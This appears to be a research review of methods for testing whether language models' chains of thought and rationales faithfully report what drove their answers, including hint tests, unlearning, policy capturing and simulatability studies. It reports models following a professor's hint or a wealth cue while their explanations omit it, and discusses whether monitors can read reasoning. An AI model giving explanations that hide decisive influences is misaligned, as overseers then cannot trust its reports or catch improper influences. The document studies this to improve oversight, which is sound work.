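The November 2026 version of their paper lists four requirements. Each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the reasoning must disclose all critical causes, and the reasoning must be sound by normal standards such as logic. Soundness is an odd requirement for faithfulness. They concede that it isn't strictly necessary, since a model can reason badly, but then call all four jointly necessary. A tester should probably leave soundness out, because a rationale can report a bad judgment accurately.

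The word "critical" is also hard to apply to aggregate judgments. The 2025 version asked for "all the relevant causal aspects", and neither version specifies how large an effect a cause must have to count. In the choice of A, removing any one of the eight considerations does not reverse the recommendation, so one reader could call none of them critical and another could call them all critical.

Barez and colleagues offer three replies to the objection that this standard is too strict for a machine because people also give reasons that didn't drive their decisions. In critical fields, investigators can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, whereas users often accept a chain of thought without checking it. Training can, deliberately or not, lead a model to leave its objectives out of its written reasoning. And researchers may examine a model's internal workings in ways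 that law and morality forbid with a person's thoughts.

### Omission as compression

Zaman and Srivastava think this approach confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness, and they ran several experiments to separate the two. Their paper appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026.

They first reproduced the usual hint-test result. They gave three small models questions from ARC-Easy, OpenbookQA and StrategyQA, three multi-step reasoning datasets. Each hint pointed to a randomly chosen answer other than the model's own. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a metadata field, or black squares marking the correct options in the example questions and the suggested option in the real one. In every combination, the chain of thought didn't acknowledge the hint for about 80% or more of the switched answers, and for nearly all of them when the hint was metadata or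 black squares.

They then gave the flagged chains of thought two further tests. The filler-token test keeps the hint in the prompt but replaces the entire chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the chain of thought passes, because the model needed it to arrive at the hinted answer. The unlearning test retrains the model to forget the content of one reasoning step and then asks the question without a chain of thought. If forgetting any one step changes the answer, the whole chain passes. Adding up Zaman and Srivastava's counts over all datasets and hints gives these totals:

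| Model | Flagged by the hint test | Passed the filler-token test | Passed the unlearning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4,570 | 1,108 of 4,570 (24%) | 809 of 3,155 (26%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 745 | 302 of 745 (41%) | 304 of 400 (76%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 2,503 | 132 of 273 (48%) | 94 of 122 (77%) |

Some totals are smaller because the unlearning test works only when the model gives the same answer with and without its chain of thought. Llama-3-8B also wrote mostly empty or broken chains of thought after seeing a hint, which left few to test.

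Pass rates vary widely between settings. None of Gemma's 83 flagged StrategyQA answers with the professor hint passed either test. Of two larger models, Qwen-3-32B passed the filler-token test on 47 of 65 flagged OpenbookQA answers with black squares, and Llama-3.3-70B passed it on 1 of 659 flagged answers with metadata.

The results show that a chain of thought can leave out the hint and still help produce the answer. But the two extra tests measure causal role, while the hint test measures coverage, so a pass on one doesn't overturn a failure on the other. A pass on the filler-token test might even worry an overseer, because it suggests that the model argued its way to the professor's answer in writing, and someone who read the whole argument still wouldn't learn about the professor.

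The tests are also less reliable than they sound. A ten-step chain of thought has ten chances to pass the unlearning test. The two tests can also disagree, because one alters the text and the other alters the model's stored knowledge. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that the two kinds of faithfulness they measure are related but asymmetric. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that without ground truth about the model's reasoning, every such test is only a proxy.

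Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared a related test with human labels. The test deletes one step at a time and measures how much the probability of the answer changes, assuming that the answer should depend more on faithful reasoning. On 633 chains of thought, it scored a faithful one above an unfaithful one only 35% of the time, less often than chance. The researchers suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing. Jia and colleagues found the same reversal when they blocked the answer's access to the whole chain of thought. The block had less effect on the model that acknowledged hints in 89.4% of cases than on the one that acknowledged them in 54.3%. Neither study used three dots as filler, but both suggest caution in treating the filler-token results as evidence of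 faithfulness.

Zaman and Srivastava's causal mediation analysis is better evidence, because it uses only reasoning that the model wrote itself. The reasoning written under the professor hint made the hinted answer more likely. It also lowered the probability of the other options, sometimes by more than the hint did directly. With the black squares hint, the effect through the reasoning was generally larger than the direct effect. A reader of such a chain of thought sees arguments that did influence the model's answer, including arguments against the alternatives, but doesn't see that a hint prompted them.

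### One mention in sixteen attempts

Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether models would mention the hint if they had more opportunities. They sampled 128 responses to each question and kept the *n* responses that gave the hinted answer. If *c* of these mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of *k* includes at least one mention is

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

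averaged over questions, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With the professor hint, Gemma's score rose to nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With metadata and black squares, the small models' scores barely moved.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that if mentions came at random, the scores should grow in a similar way for every hint. They take the contrast as a sign that the professor hint is often missing only because the explanation is incomplete. But random mentions would produce the same contrast if they were simply more common for some hints than for others. If each response has a chance *p* of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in *k* responses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The hint tests on single responses supply a value of *p* for each dataset. Applying the formula to each dataset and averaging gives:

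| Model and hint | Mention rate in one response | Expected score at *k* = 16 | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, professor | 19% | 96% | Nearly 90% |
| Llama-3-8B, professor | 4% | 41% | Below 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, professor | 2% | 29% | Below 50% |
| Gemma-3-4B, metadata | 0.6% | 10% | Little change |

The calculation is rough, since mention rates may differ between single responses and sampled ones. Still, different starting rates are enough to explain both the steep curve and the flat ones. The steady rise that Zaman and Srivastava also cite adds no evidence, because the chance of at least one mention can't fall as *k* grows.

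Errors by the judge may have raised the scores further. In the hand-labelled sample, the judge reported a mention in 11% of the chains of thought that didn't contain one. If such errors were random, the judge would report at least one false mention in a set of 16 responses about 85% of the time. The low rates in the rest of the table show that the judge didn't err this often in every setting, but a measure that needs only one mention is very sensitive to false ones.

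A high score also does little for someone who has only one explanation, even if another sample contains a better one. About four in five of Gemma's single responses to the professor hint didn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava anticipate the charge of cherry-picking and reply that the hint probably shapes the reasoning in every run, whether or not the model mentions it, citing the mediation results. That may well be right, but it would mean that most of the explanations omitted an influence that was present every time, which supports the reader's complaint. Repeated sampling is more useful for discovering influences than for defending any particular explanation.

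### What "incomplete" can excuse

If any omission can count as compression, no omission can show that an explanation is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava suggest, as a practical limit, that an explanation has enough detail if an observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction. But they accept that an explanation could meet this criterion without mentioning the hint. An argument for answer B lets anyone predict B, regardless of why the model made that argument.

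A size cut-off gives a firmer limit. A hint that reversed the answer had a large effect by any measure, and mentioning it takes half a sentence. Lack of space is also a poor explanation for the omission, because the chains of thought that omitted cues in Anthropic's 2025 experiments tended to be the longer ones. Zaman and Srivastava attribute much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but they didn't test this directly, because their larger budget allowed more responses, not longer ones.

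A tester can check which of the smaller influences the model leaves out. A model that is only saving space should drop the smallest first. The rationale for A does omit the smallest, the uncrowded area, at 0.2. But tractability, team fit, resemblance and time to first result are all the same size, and the rationale mentions only tractability. One rationale proves nothing, because the model has to break ties somehow. If it mentioned tractability in nearly all its rationales and resemblance in almost none, saving space would no longer explain the difference.

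In the 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues move some way towards this distinction. They call explanations that hide an internal shortcut "lossy, not false", and useful once someone has validated them. But they still call explanations that omit a decisive hint "actively misleading", and they reply to Zaman and Srivastava that any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains dangerous. The distinction isn't always easy to draw. One of their examples of a shortcut is Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined something like a lookup table with a rough calculation, but when asked, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That explanation seems to give a false reason as well as leave out the shortcut.

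### Doubts about testing self-explanations at all

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations, which are a model's own written accounts of its decisions. Many of these tests change the input and observe the output, and they rest on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, but a language model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt. The second is that a model treats similar inputs alike when its reasoning is similar, but removing a comma can change the answer. The third, called the linearity assumption, is that parts of the input contribute independently to the output, but models sometimes still predict a text's sentiment after researchers remove every word that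 expresses it.

Better experiments can address the first two problems. A tester can run each version many times and measure separately how much harmless rewording changes the choice. The third problem is more serious for research decisions. If the tester rewrites A to hide its resemblance to past papers, the model may still recognize the line of work from its training and make the same choice, even though the resemblance influenced it.

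Herrewijnen and colleagues would also judge self-explanations by their actionability, or how well they help people make decisions. They regard this as a complement to faithfulness, since nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But they also suggest that decision-makers treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as faithful accounts of how the model decided. These two positions are compatible only where the reader can check the arguments independently. A team can look up A's compute cost, but it would find it much harder to check that A is the more important problem. The paper is an opinion piece and doesn't test its proposals.

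### Matching the standard to the use

Someone who only wants arguments to weigh for themselves may not need a faithful rationale, as long as they can check each argument against the project files. If they can't, they need a rationale that meets at least the standard of truth, so that they know which arguments influenced the model's judgment.

An organization that plans to let a model screen hundreds of proposals should care most about whether the explanations help a reader predict the model's decisions, and can tolerate omissions that rarely lead the reader to expect the wrong one. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures this by how much a predictor's accuracy improves when it can read the chain of thought. The paper measures monitorability separately, by changing a model's answer and checking whether a monitor can detect the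 influence from the chain of thought alone.

Causal role is a useful standard for monitors that read a chain of thought to catch bad behaviour, because a model that has to reason in writing has less scope to hide what it is doing. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested this on eleven models. With simple hints, every model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than its no-hint baseline would explain. When following the hint took some computation, little of this excess remained, with one clear exception, Qwen3.5-122B. But reasoning that helps cause a decision can still omit an influence, so an auditor looking for improper influences also needs coverage. The cut-off for which influences an explanation must mention should depend on the kind of influence. The influence of a job applicant's ethnicity matters even at 0.1, while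 an auditor might ignore the influence of a research area being uncrowded at 0.2.

The team choosing between A and B needs coverage and proportion because it may want to correct the recommendation for factors it values differently. If the team gives no credit for resemblance to past papers, it should treat the model's 75% preference for A as 69%. The team can't make that correction from the rationale, which never mentions resemblance, even though resemblance counted for as much as tractability.

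## Comparing the weights a rationale states with the weights a judge uses

In the invented case, the table shows how much resemblance to past papers counted. With a real model, an experimenter has to estimate such weights from the model's decisions. Psychologists have a method for this called policy capturing, in which they collect many decisions from one judge and use regression to find the weights that best reproduce them. The experimenter can then compare these fitted weights with the weights the judge states.

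### The lens model

Policy capturing grew out of the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik published in 1952. Someone judging a stranger's intelligence can't see intelligence directly and has to infer it from signs such as vocabulary. Brunswik's idea was that the judgment and the truth both depend on these signs, though perhaps in different ways. According to Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, a series of papers in 1964 helped turn this idea into two regression equations:

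judgment = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ + error

truth = *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + … + *c*ₖ*x*ₖ + error

Each *x* is a consideration. The *b*s are the judge's weights, and the *c*s are the weights that best predict the truth. A test of faithfulness needs only the first equation, because faithfulness depends on how the judge decided, not on whether the judge was right. This is useful for judgments about research directions, where the truth may take years to appear.

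Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks. On average, people's judgments correlated at 0.80 with the predictions of the first equation. The method also works outside the laboratory. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) lists studies of admissions committees, loan officers, literary critics and trout hatchery employees, and one that predicted the roll-call votes of US senators. In these studies, a weighted sum accounted for most of the predictable variation.

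### How to capture a model's weights

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, applied the method to language models, and their experiment illustrates most of the steps.

1. List the considerations that might matter. For the choice between A and B, these are the eight in the table.
2. Write many cases in which the considerations vary independently. Freedman and Toni had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, such as efficacy and safety, rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on all of them.
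3. Collect the decisions. For each theme, the researchers wrote 400 problems. They showed each one in two attribute orders and with the labels A and B swapped, and sampled every version three times. This gave 4,800 decisions for each model setting.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which estimates one weight per consideration from the differences between the options.
5. Check the weights on new cases. On 100 further problems per theme, the regressions predicted 80.4% of the models' choices.
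6. Ask the judge for its weights in a separate session. In the same session, a model could reread its decisions and work out the weights from them, as an outsider could.
7. Compare the two sets of weights, one consideration at a time.

This method needs relatively few decisions because each one provides information about all the weights. Suppose the experimenter writes cases in which A is randomly one unit better or one unit worse than B on each of the eight considerations. About 430 decisions would then give an 80% chance of detecting a weight of 0.3, such as that of resemblance. Removing resemblance from the original case took about 1,740 runs to give the same chance. The difference is partly because turning an advantage into a disadvantage moves the sum twice as far as removing it.

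Fitted weights describe how the model tends to decide across many cases, but a rationale explains one decision. If the model weighed A and B unusually in that decision, the fitted weights wouldn't show it.

### A high correlation with a consideration missing

Most studies summarize the comparison with a correlation between the fitted and the stated weights. The invented case shows how much a correlation can leave out. A and B differ by one unit on every consideration, so the contributions in the original table are also the weights. Suppose the regression recovers these weights exactly, and the model could state either of two sets of weights. In the first set, every weight is correct except the one for resemblance, which is zero. In the second, every weight has the correct sign, but all are the same size.

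| Consideration | Fitted weight | Stated, with resemblance left out | Stated, directions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Novelty | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1 |
| Tractability | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1 |
| Fit with the team's skills | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1 |
| Resemblance to past successful papers | +0.3 | 0 | +1 |
| Uncrowded area | +0.2 | +0.2 | +1 |
| Compute cost | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1 |
| Time to first result | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1 |
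| **Correlation with fitted weights** | | **0.96** | **0.95** |

Both correlations look excellent, even though the first set of stated weights assigns no influence to the factor the team most wants to know about, and the second contains no information about relative weight. Much of the agreement comes from the signs of the weights, and anyone could guess that importance counts in favor and cost counts against. If we compare only the sizes of the weights, the first correlation drops to 0.82, and the second can't be calculated because the stated sizes are all the same.

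The omission is easy to see in the row for resemblance, so the experimenter should report the gap for each consideration and its margin of error. With 1,000 decisions, the margin on each weight would be about ±0.14, which is small enough to distinguish a weight of 0.3 from zero but not from 0.2.

### When the fitted weights are misleading

A gap between stated and fitted weights counts against the rationale only if the fitted weights are right, and they can be wrong when considerations are correlated. In real proposals, tractable projects probably tend to look like past successes. If the two ratings correlated at 0.9, detecting the weight of resemblance would take about 2,300 decisions instead of 430. If the experimenter had not thought to include resemblance in the regression, most of its influence would be attributed to tractability, whose fitted weight would be roughly 0.57 instead of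 0.3. The rationale for A mentions tractability, so it would appear to include a major influence on the decision even though it omits resemblance.

Writing cases in which the considerations vary independently avoids this problem, but some of those cases may look strange, and a judge may treat them differently. *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024), a study of how people choose homes, left out extreme values so that no combination would seem unreasonable.

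Interactions between factors cause a different error. Suppose a model gives compute cost a weight of −1.2 for poor laboratories and zero for rich ones. Over an even mix of cases, the regression would give a weight of about −0.6, which is wrong for both. If the model wrote that cost played no part because the laboratory was rich, the comparison would make a true statement look false. The experimenter can add an interaction term for cost and budget, but has to suspect the interaction first.

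Some judges use shortcuts instead of weighing every factor. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested for three common ones: deciding on a single attribute, treating every attribute considered as equally important, and noting which option is better on each attribute but ignoring by how much. Only 40% of their participants used none of these. A model that counted advantages would also choose A, by six to two, but it couldn't report that it had counted if it were asked only for eight graded weights. Morris and colleagues therefore fitted several models of choice to each person's decisions and asked people about the shortcuts as well as the weights.

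The experimenter and the judge may also mean different things by the same word. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much they valued seven qualities in AI responses, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 responses. People who gave a quality high priority tended to favour responses from models that other participants had rated highly on it. But the researchers found no such tendency when they measured the quality by a text feature designed to match it. Features that the survey hadn't asked about, such as length, were related to the ratings at least as strongly as these text measures. An experimenter who scores novelty by counting similar papers could likewise conclude that a model misstates the weight of novelty, when the model uses a different definition of novelty.

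Accurate predictions don't rule out these problems. Slovic and colleagues report that Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed that a weighted sum fits well even with poor weights, provided that more of each consideration consistently points the same way and the data contain some error. In Cash and Oppenheimer's first study, participants chose among three homes at a time over two sessions. Weights fitted to one session predicted about 83% of the choices in the other, and the weights people stated predicted about 81%, yet the two sets of weights correlated at only about 0.54. Testing weights on new cases can therefore reveal a bad set, but it can't identify the right set among several that predict almost equally well.

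### Fitted weights for AI judges

With enough data, the fitted weights of a language model can be very stable. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated the weights of 21 AI judges, language models that decide which of two responses is better. They gave the judges 50,013 pairs of responses and asked for an overall winner. In separate queries, they asked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. They then fitted a logistic regression that predicted each judge's overall choices from its own attribute judgments.

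When Cao and colleagues fitted each judge's weights separately on two halves of the data, the two sets agreed closely, with reliability from 0.911 to 0.986 after the standard correction for half-sized samples. But weights from different judges correlated at only 0.609 on average. To check whether this was just because the judges saw the responses differently, the researchers refitted every judge's weights on one shared set of attribute judgments. The correlation was then 0.575, and predictive accuracy was about 0.82 with both methods. The judges therefore seem to weigh attributes differently, sometimes in surprising ways. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, weighted empathy more than correctness.

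In one of the study's examples, 19 judges compared two answers to a question about home workouts. All 19 found answer B more specific, and all 18 that judged insight consistently found answer A more insightful, but they split 8 to 11 on which was better overall. A rationale stating that A is more insightful and B more specific would be accurate but would fit either verdict. To explain the verdict, it would also have to state how much each quality counted.

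Naming the criteria in the prompt doesn't reliably set a judge's weights either. Cao and colleagues gave four judges six criteria taken from the weights that best predicted a set of reference labels. Qwen3.5-4B's agreement with the labels rose from 63.8% to 66.8%, but its weights moved further from those target weights. The other three judges' weights moved closer. A judge that cites the criteria it was given may therefore still weigh them differently than their author intended.

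The researchers never asked the judges about their own weights, so the study doesn't test whether the judges know them. The researchers also caution that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, "not its internal computation", and that judges may combine attributes in ways that a weighted sum can't represent. Two models could have identical fitted weights even if one adds up advantages and disadvantages and the other compares each project with remembered successes.

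### Asking models for their weights

Freedman and Toni asked for the simplest kind of report, in which each model chose an option and named the one attribute that mattered most. In 61.0% of cases, this was the attribute that contributed most to the choice the regression predicted. When the researchers asked the model in a fresh session to score how decisive each attribute was, the top-scoring attribute matched 61.3% of the time.

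The first figure, 61%, is better than guessing, but not by much. A model normally names an attribute that favours the option it chose, and at most three attributes did. If the researchers drew the attribute levels evenly, picking one of these at random would match about half the time. The highest achievable score was only about 80%, because a model that chose A when the regression predicted B would name an attribute favouring A rather than B. The match rate varied widely, from 37% for GPT-5-nano without extended reasoning on the software problems to 85% for GPT-5-mini with it on the policy problems. The models were better at leaving out irrelevant attributes. When one of the drug attributes was the symmetry of the packaging, they named it 0.3% of the time.

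A model could get some of these answers right by knowing what usually matters in a drug. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ruled this out by giving two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, preferences that nobody could guess. They assigned each of 100 characters one kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. Each kind of decision involved five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They trained the models on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights.

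The researchers had the models make 5,000 new choices and fitted weights to them. The fitted weights correlated with the random targets at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. The researchers also asked the models, in separate sessions, how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The table shows the correlations between the reported and fitted weights.

| Who reported the weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
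|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the preference training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models, which had never learned the preferences, got the same questions as a control. Their near-zero correlations show that general knowledge couldn't produce the right answers. To train self-report, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They then tested the models on 100 new characters for whom they had trained no preferences. Reports of these native preferences also improved, so the models had learned more than the answers for particular characters.

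The correlations are limited evidence that the models reported the sizes of the weights accurately, because a model can score well by getting only the directions right. If weights are spread evenly from −100 to +100, a model that reports every direction correctly but gives all the weights the same size scores about 0.87. If it gets the direction right for only 81% of attributes, it scores 0.54. The result does show that the models could report something about preferences that their training had never put into words, but the correlation alone can't establish that they could report how much each attribute counted.

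Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models examined their own decision-making to answer. Training a model to choose low ceilings may also have trained it to say it prefers them, without the model examining how it decides. For someone who only wants accurate reports, how the model produces them matters less than whether the accuracy carries over to new kinds of decision, and the researchers tested only choices between options with listed attributes. They also discarded reports that left out an attribute. Their experiments therefore measure what a model can report when given the list of attributes, whereas a judge writing a rationale also decides which considerations to mention.

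### How well people know their own weights

Psychologists long doubted that people could do much better. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that people couldn't accurately identify what had influenced their opinion of a film or their choice of socks. They argued that people explain their judgments with theories about what ought to have mattered, and are right only when the theory happens to be right. A 1971 review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had already found that stated weights only partly matched weights estimated by regression. But Slovic and colleagues thought Nisbett and Wilson's criticism might be overstated, because researchers had often confirmed people's accounts of their choices with other data.

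Later work paid more attention to how researchers measure insight. Chen and colleagues cite Reilly and Doherty (1992), *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, for the view that people have some real insight, but how much depends on the measure. Rakow (2014) points out in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that such studies compare two reconstructions of a judge's policy, one from statistics and one from the judge's own description, so a mismatch could come from either. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included their colleagues' policies. They were no better at recognizing the policies they had stated than the ones researchers had derived statistically. So a doctor's failure to recognize a fitted policy doesn't necessarily mean the regression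 is wrong.

Noise in the stated and fitted weights also lowers the correlation between them. Cash and Oppenheimer asked participants to divide 100% among six attributes of a home, then repeated the whole study a day or two later. Stated weights correlated at 0.76 between the sessions, but fitted weights correlated at only 0.47. Even perfect self-knowledge would therefore produce a correlation of only about 0.60 between stated and fitted weights (the square root of 0.76 × 0.47), so the observed 0.54 is close to the maximum. But Cash and Oppenheimer think much of the noise came from people applying their preferences inconsistently, and it seems too generous to say that people know their weights if those weights change from one day to the next. The AI judges in *JudgeProfile* had much more stable fitted weights, so this kind of noise would explain little of any mismatch between their stated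 and fitted weights.

Morris and colleagues found the most favourable results for people. In their five main studies, 723 participants made choices and 421 acted as observers. Each chooser made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much each attribute had counted. The researchers had told the choosers to pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to report on it.

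| Choices | Average correlation, all choosers | Choosers who used a single attribute | Average correlation without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | About half | 0.75 |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | About half | 0.82 |
| Films | 0.57 | 15% | 0.52 |

Someone who decides on size alone can get a perfect correlation by saying so. Such people account for many of the near-perfect scores, but excluding them lowers the averages only a little. The results also held when the researchers left out the attributes that people said they had ignored. Before seeing any results, 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the homes, and only three predicted 0.80.

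These figures aren't comparable with the 0.54 from Cash and Oppenheimer, who took one attribute at a time and checked whether the people who said it mattered more to them actually weighted it more. Morris and colleagues correlated the nine weights within each person, and the weights had directions, so common knowledge, such as that traffic is unpleasant, could raise a participant's correlation. The observers' results indicate how much this raised the correlations. Each observer saw all the choices of one chooser and earned a bonus for working out the weights. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the choosers. The difference is better evidence of self-knowledge than the raw correlations are, although the choosers could also have drawn on what they already knew about their own tastes.

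People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Only 35% to 47% correctly reported which of the three shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. The choices were also unusually easy to report on, because a table displayed every attribute. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of attributes that aren't listed for them, as in most real decisions. For example, a research proposal doesn't state how closely it resembles past successful papers.

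Plunkett and colleagues point out that their trained models reported their weights about as well as the people in the first study of homes did. The similar figures don't mean that a model's rationale deserves as much trust as a person's, because the models reported on five attributes and the people on nine, and the models' weights included preferences that could not be guessed from background knowledge.

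### Checking an explanation nobody prompted for weights

The team choosing between A and B has a paragraph of reasons, not a list of stated weights, so the comparison of effects with citations in *Walk the Talk?* suits its case better. To measure the effects, a second language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question to remove or change one at a time. The researchers collect 50 answers to each version and measure how far the answers shift:

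effect = Σ *q* ln(*q* / *p*)

Here *p* is the probability of each answer to the original question, *q* is its probability after the change, and the sum runs over the possible answers. If there are several changed versions, the researchers average the effect over them. If removing resemblance lowers the chance of A from 75% to 69%, the effect is 0.69 × ln(0.69/0.75) + 0.31 × ln(0.31/0.25), or about 0.009.

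Fifty answers are far too few to measure such a small effect. The researchers therefore fit a single statistical model to all the questions in a dataset, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size. If gender influences one hiring decision, for example, it probably influences others. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and their citation rates.

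On 30 questions designed to bring out social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. The uncertainty is large with so few questions. GPT-3.5's range on the bias questions, for instance, is 0.42 to 1.00.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks which is incompetent. GPT-3.5's explanations always cited the tasks the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.37 on its answers. They cited the men's wealth only 2% of the time, although its effect was 0.28. The score for this question was still 0.72, so the problem in the invented table also occurs with a real model. In a medical question about a patient who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, at 0.32. Claude's explanations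 never mentioned it, but they always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

The effect measure has two weaknesses for judgments with many modest considerations. It doesn't record whether a consideration counts for or against an option, so an explanation can present a drawback as an advantage without losing points. It also rises roughly with the square of a consideration's weight. In the invented case, importance has an effect of 0.027, three times that of resemblance, although its weight is less than twice as large. Leaving out several small influences therefore lowers an explanation's score only slightly. If the model gave the same rationale for A every time, it would score about 0.75, equal to the best result on the bias questions, even though the rationale omits half of the considerations.

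Correlated concepts are a problem here too, and the researchers acknowledge that their method sometimes fails to handle them. If the model can infer a removed concept from the rest of the text, the measured effect will be too small. Changing several concepts together might solve this, but the researchers leave it to future work. Until then, a small measured effect is weak evidence that the model ignored a concept. A large effect from a concept that the explanations rarely mention is much stronger evidence of an omission, and a team should look for such concepts before looking at the score.

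## Testing whether the rationale predicts other decisions

To compare stated and fitted weights, an experimenter must be able to list the considerations and measure each one. A simulatability test needs less preparation. The tester gives the rationale to an observer and checks whether it helps the observer predict what the judge will decide in related cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues ran the largest recent test of this kind on language models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026).

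### How the test works

1. The judge, a language model, reads a case, answers a question about it and explains the answer. For example, it decides that a patient has heart disease.
2. The tester picks a related case, such as a patient who differs only in age.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees both cases and the judge's answer to the first. It predicts the judge's answer to the second.
4. The predictor tries again, this time with the judge's explanation.
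5. The judge answers the second case, and the tester marks both predictions.

The predictor has to predict the judge's answer, not the correct answer. If a judge gives age too much weight and its explanation reveals this, the explanation should improve the predictions.

A predictor that is usually right without the explanation has little left to gain from it. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the room for improvement and call the result normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

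NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanation removed a net 30% of the predictor's errors. A score of 1 means the predictor made no mistakes with the explanation, and a negative score means the explanation made its predictions worse.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Six are tables describing people, and the judge had to predict outcomes such as whether a patient's breast cancer had returned or whether an employee would soon leave. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, and both came from the table, so the combinations of features were realistic. The seventh dataset consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five models acted as predictors.

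Every judge's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy on average, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and NSG of 11% to 37%. The last column of the table gives the share of pairs on which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Judge | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
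| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 31% | 5.8% |

The scores varied much more between datasets, from 43% on diabetes to 6% on the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma models made the predictions worse, with an NSG of −30% for Gemma 3 12B. Like the dilemmas, a choice between research directions has no answer key, so the average result may not apply to it.

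Some of the gain came from reducing the predictors' tendency to expect changes that did not happen. When the judge had kept its answer, predictors expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. Any decent argument for the original answer might have had some of this effect, whoever wrote it.

To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. The judge's own explanations scored higher in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. The GPT-5 models scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those from other models. The researchers take the difference as a sign that models have information about their own decisions that an outsider can't work out.

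That seems a fair reading, but the substitute explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of an explanation's score may therefore reflect what models have in common, so a tester should report the score for a substitute explanation next to it. The judges' own explanations may still be faithful, because if two models weigh a patient's symptoms in the same way, one model's explanation can be accurate about the other.

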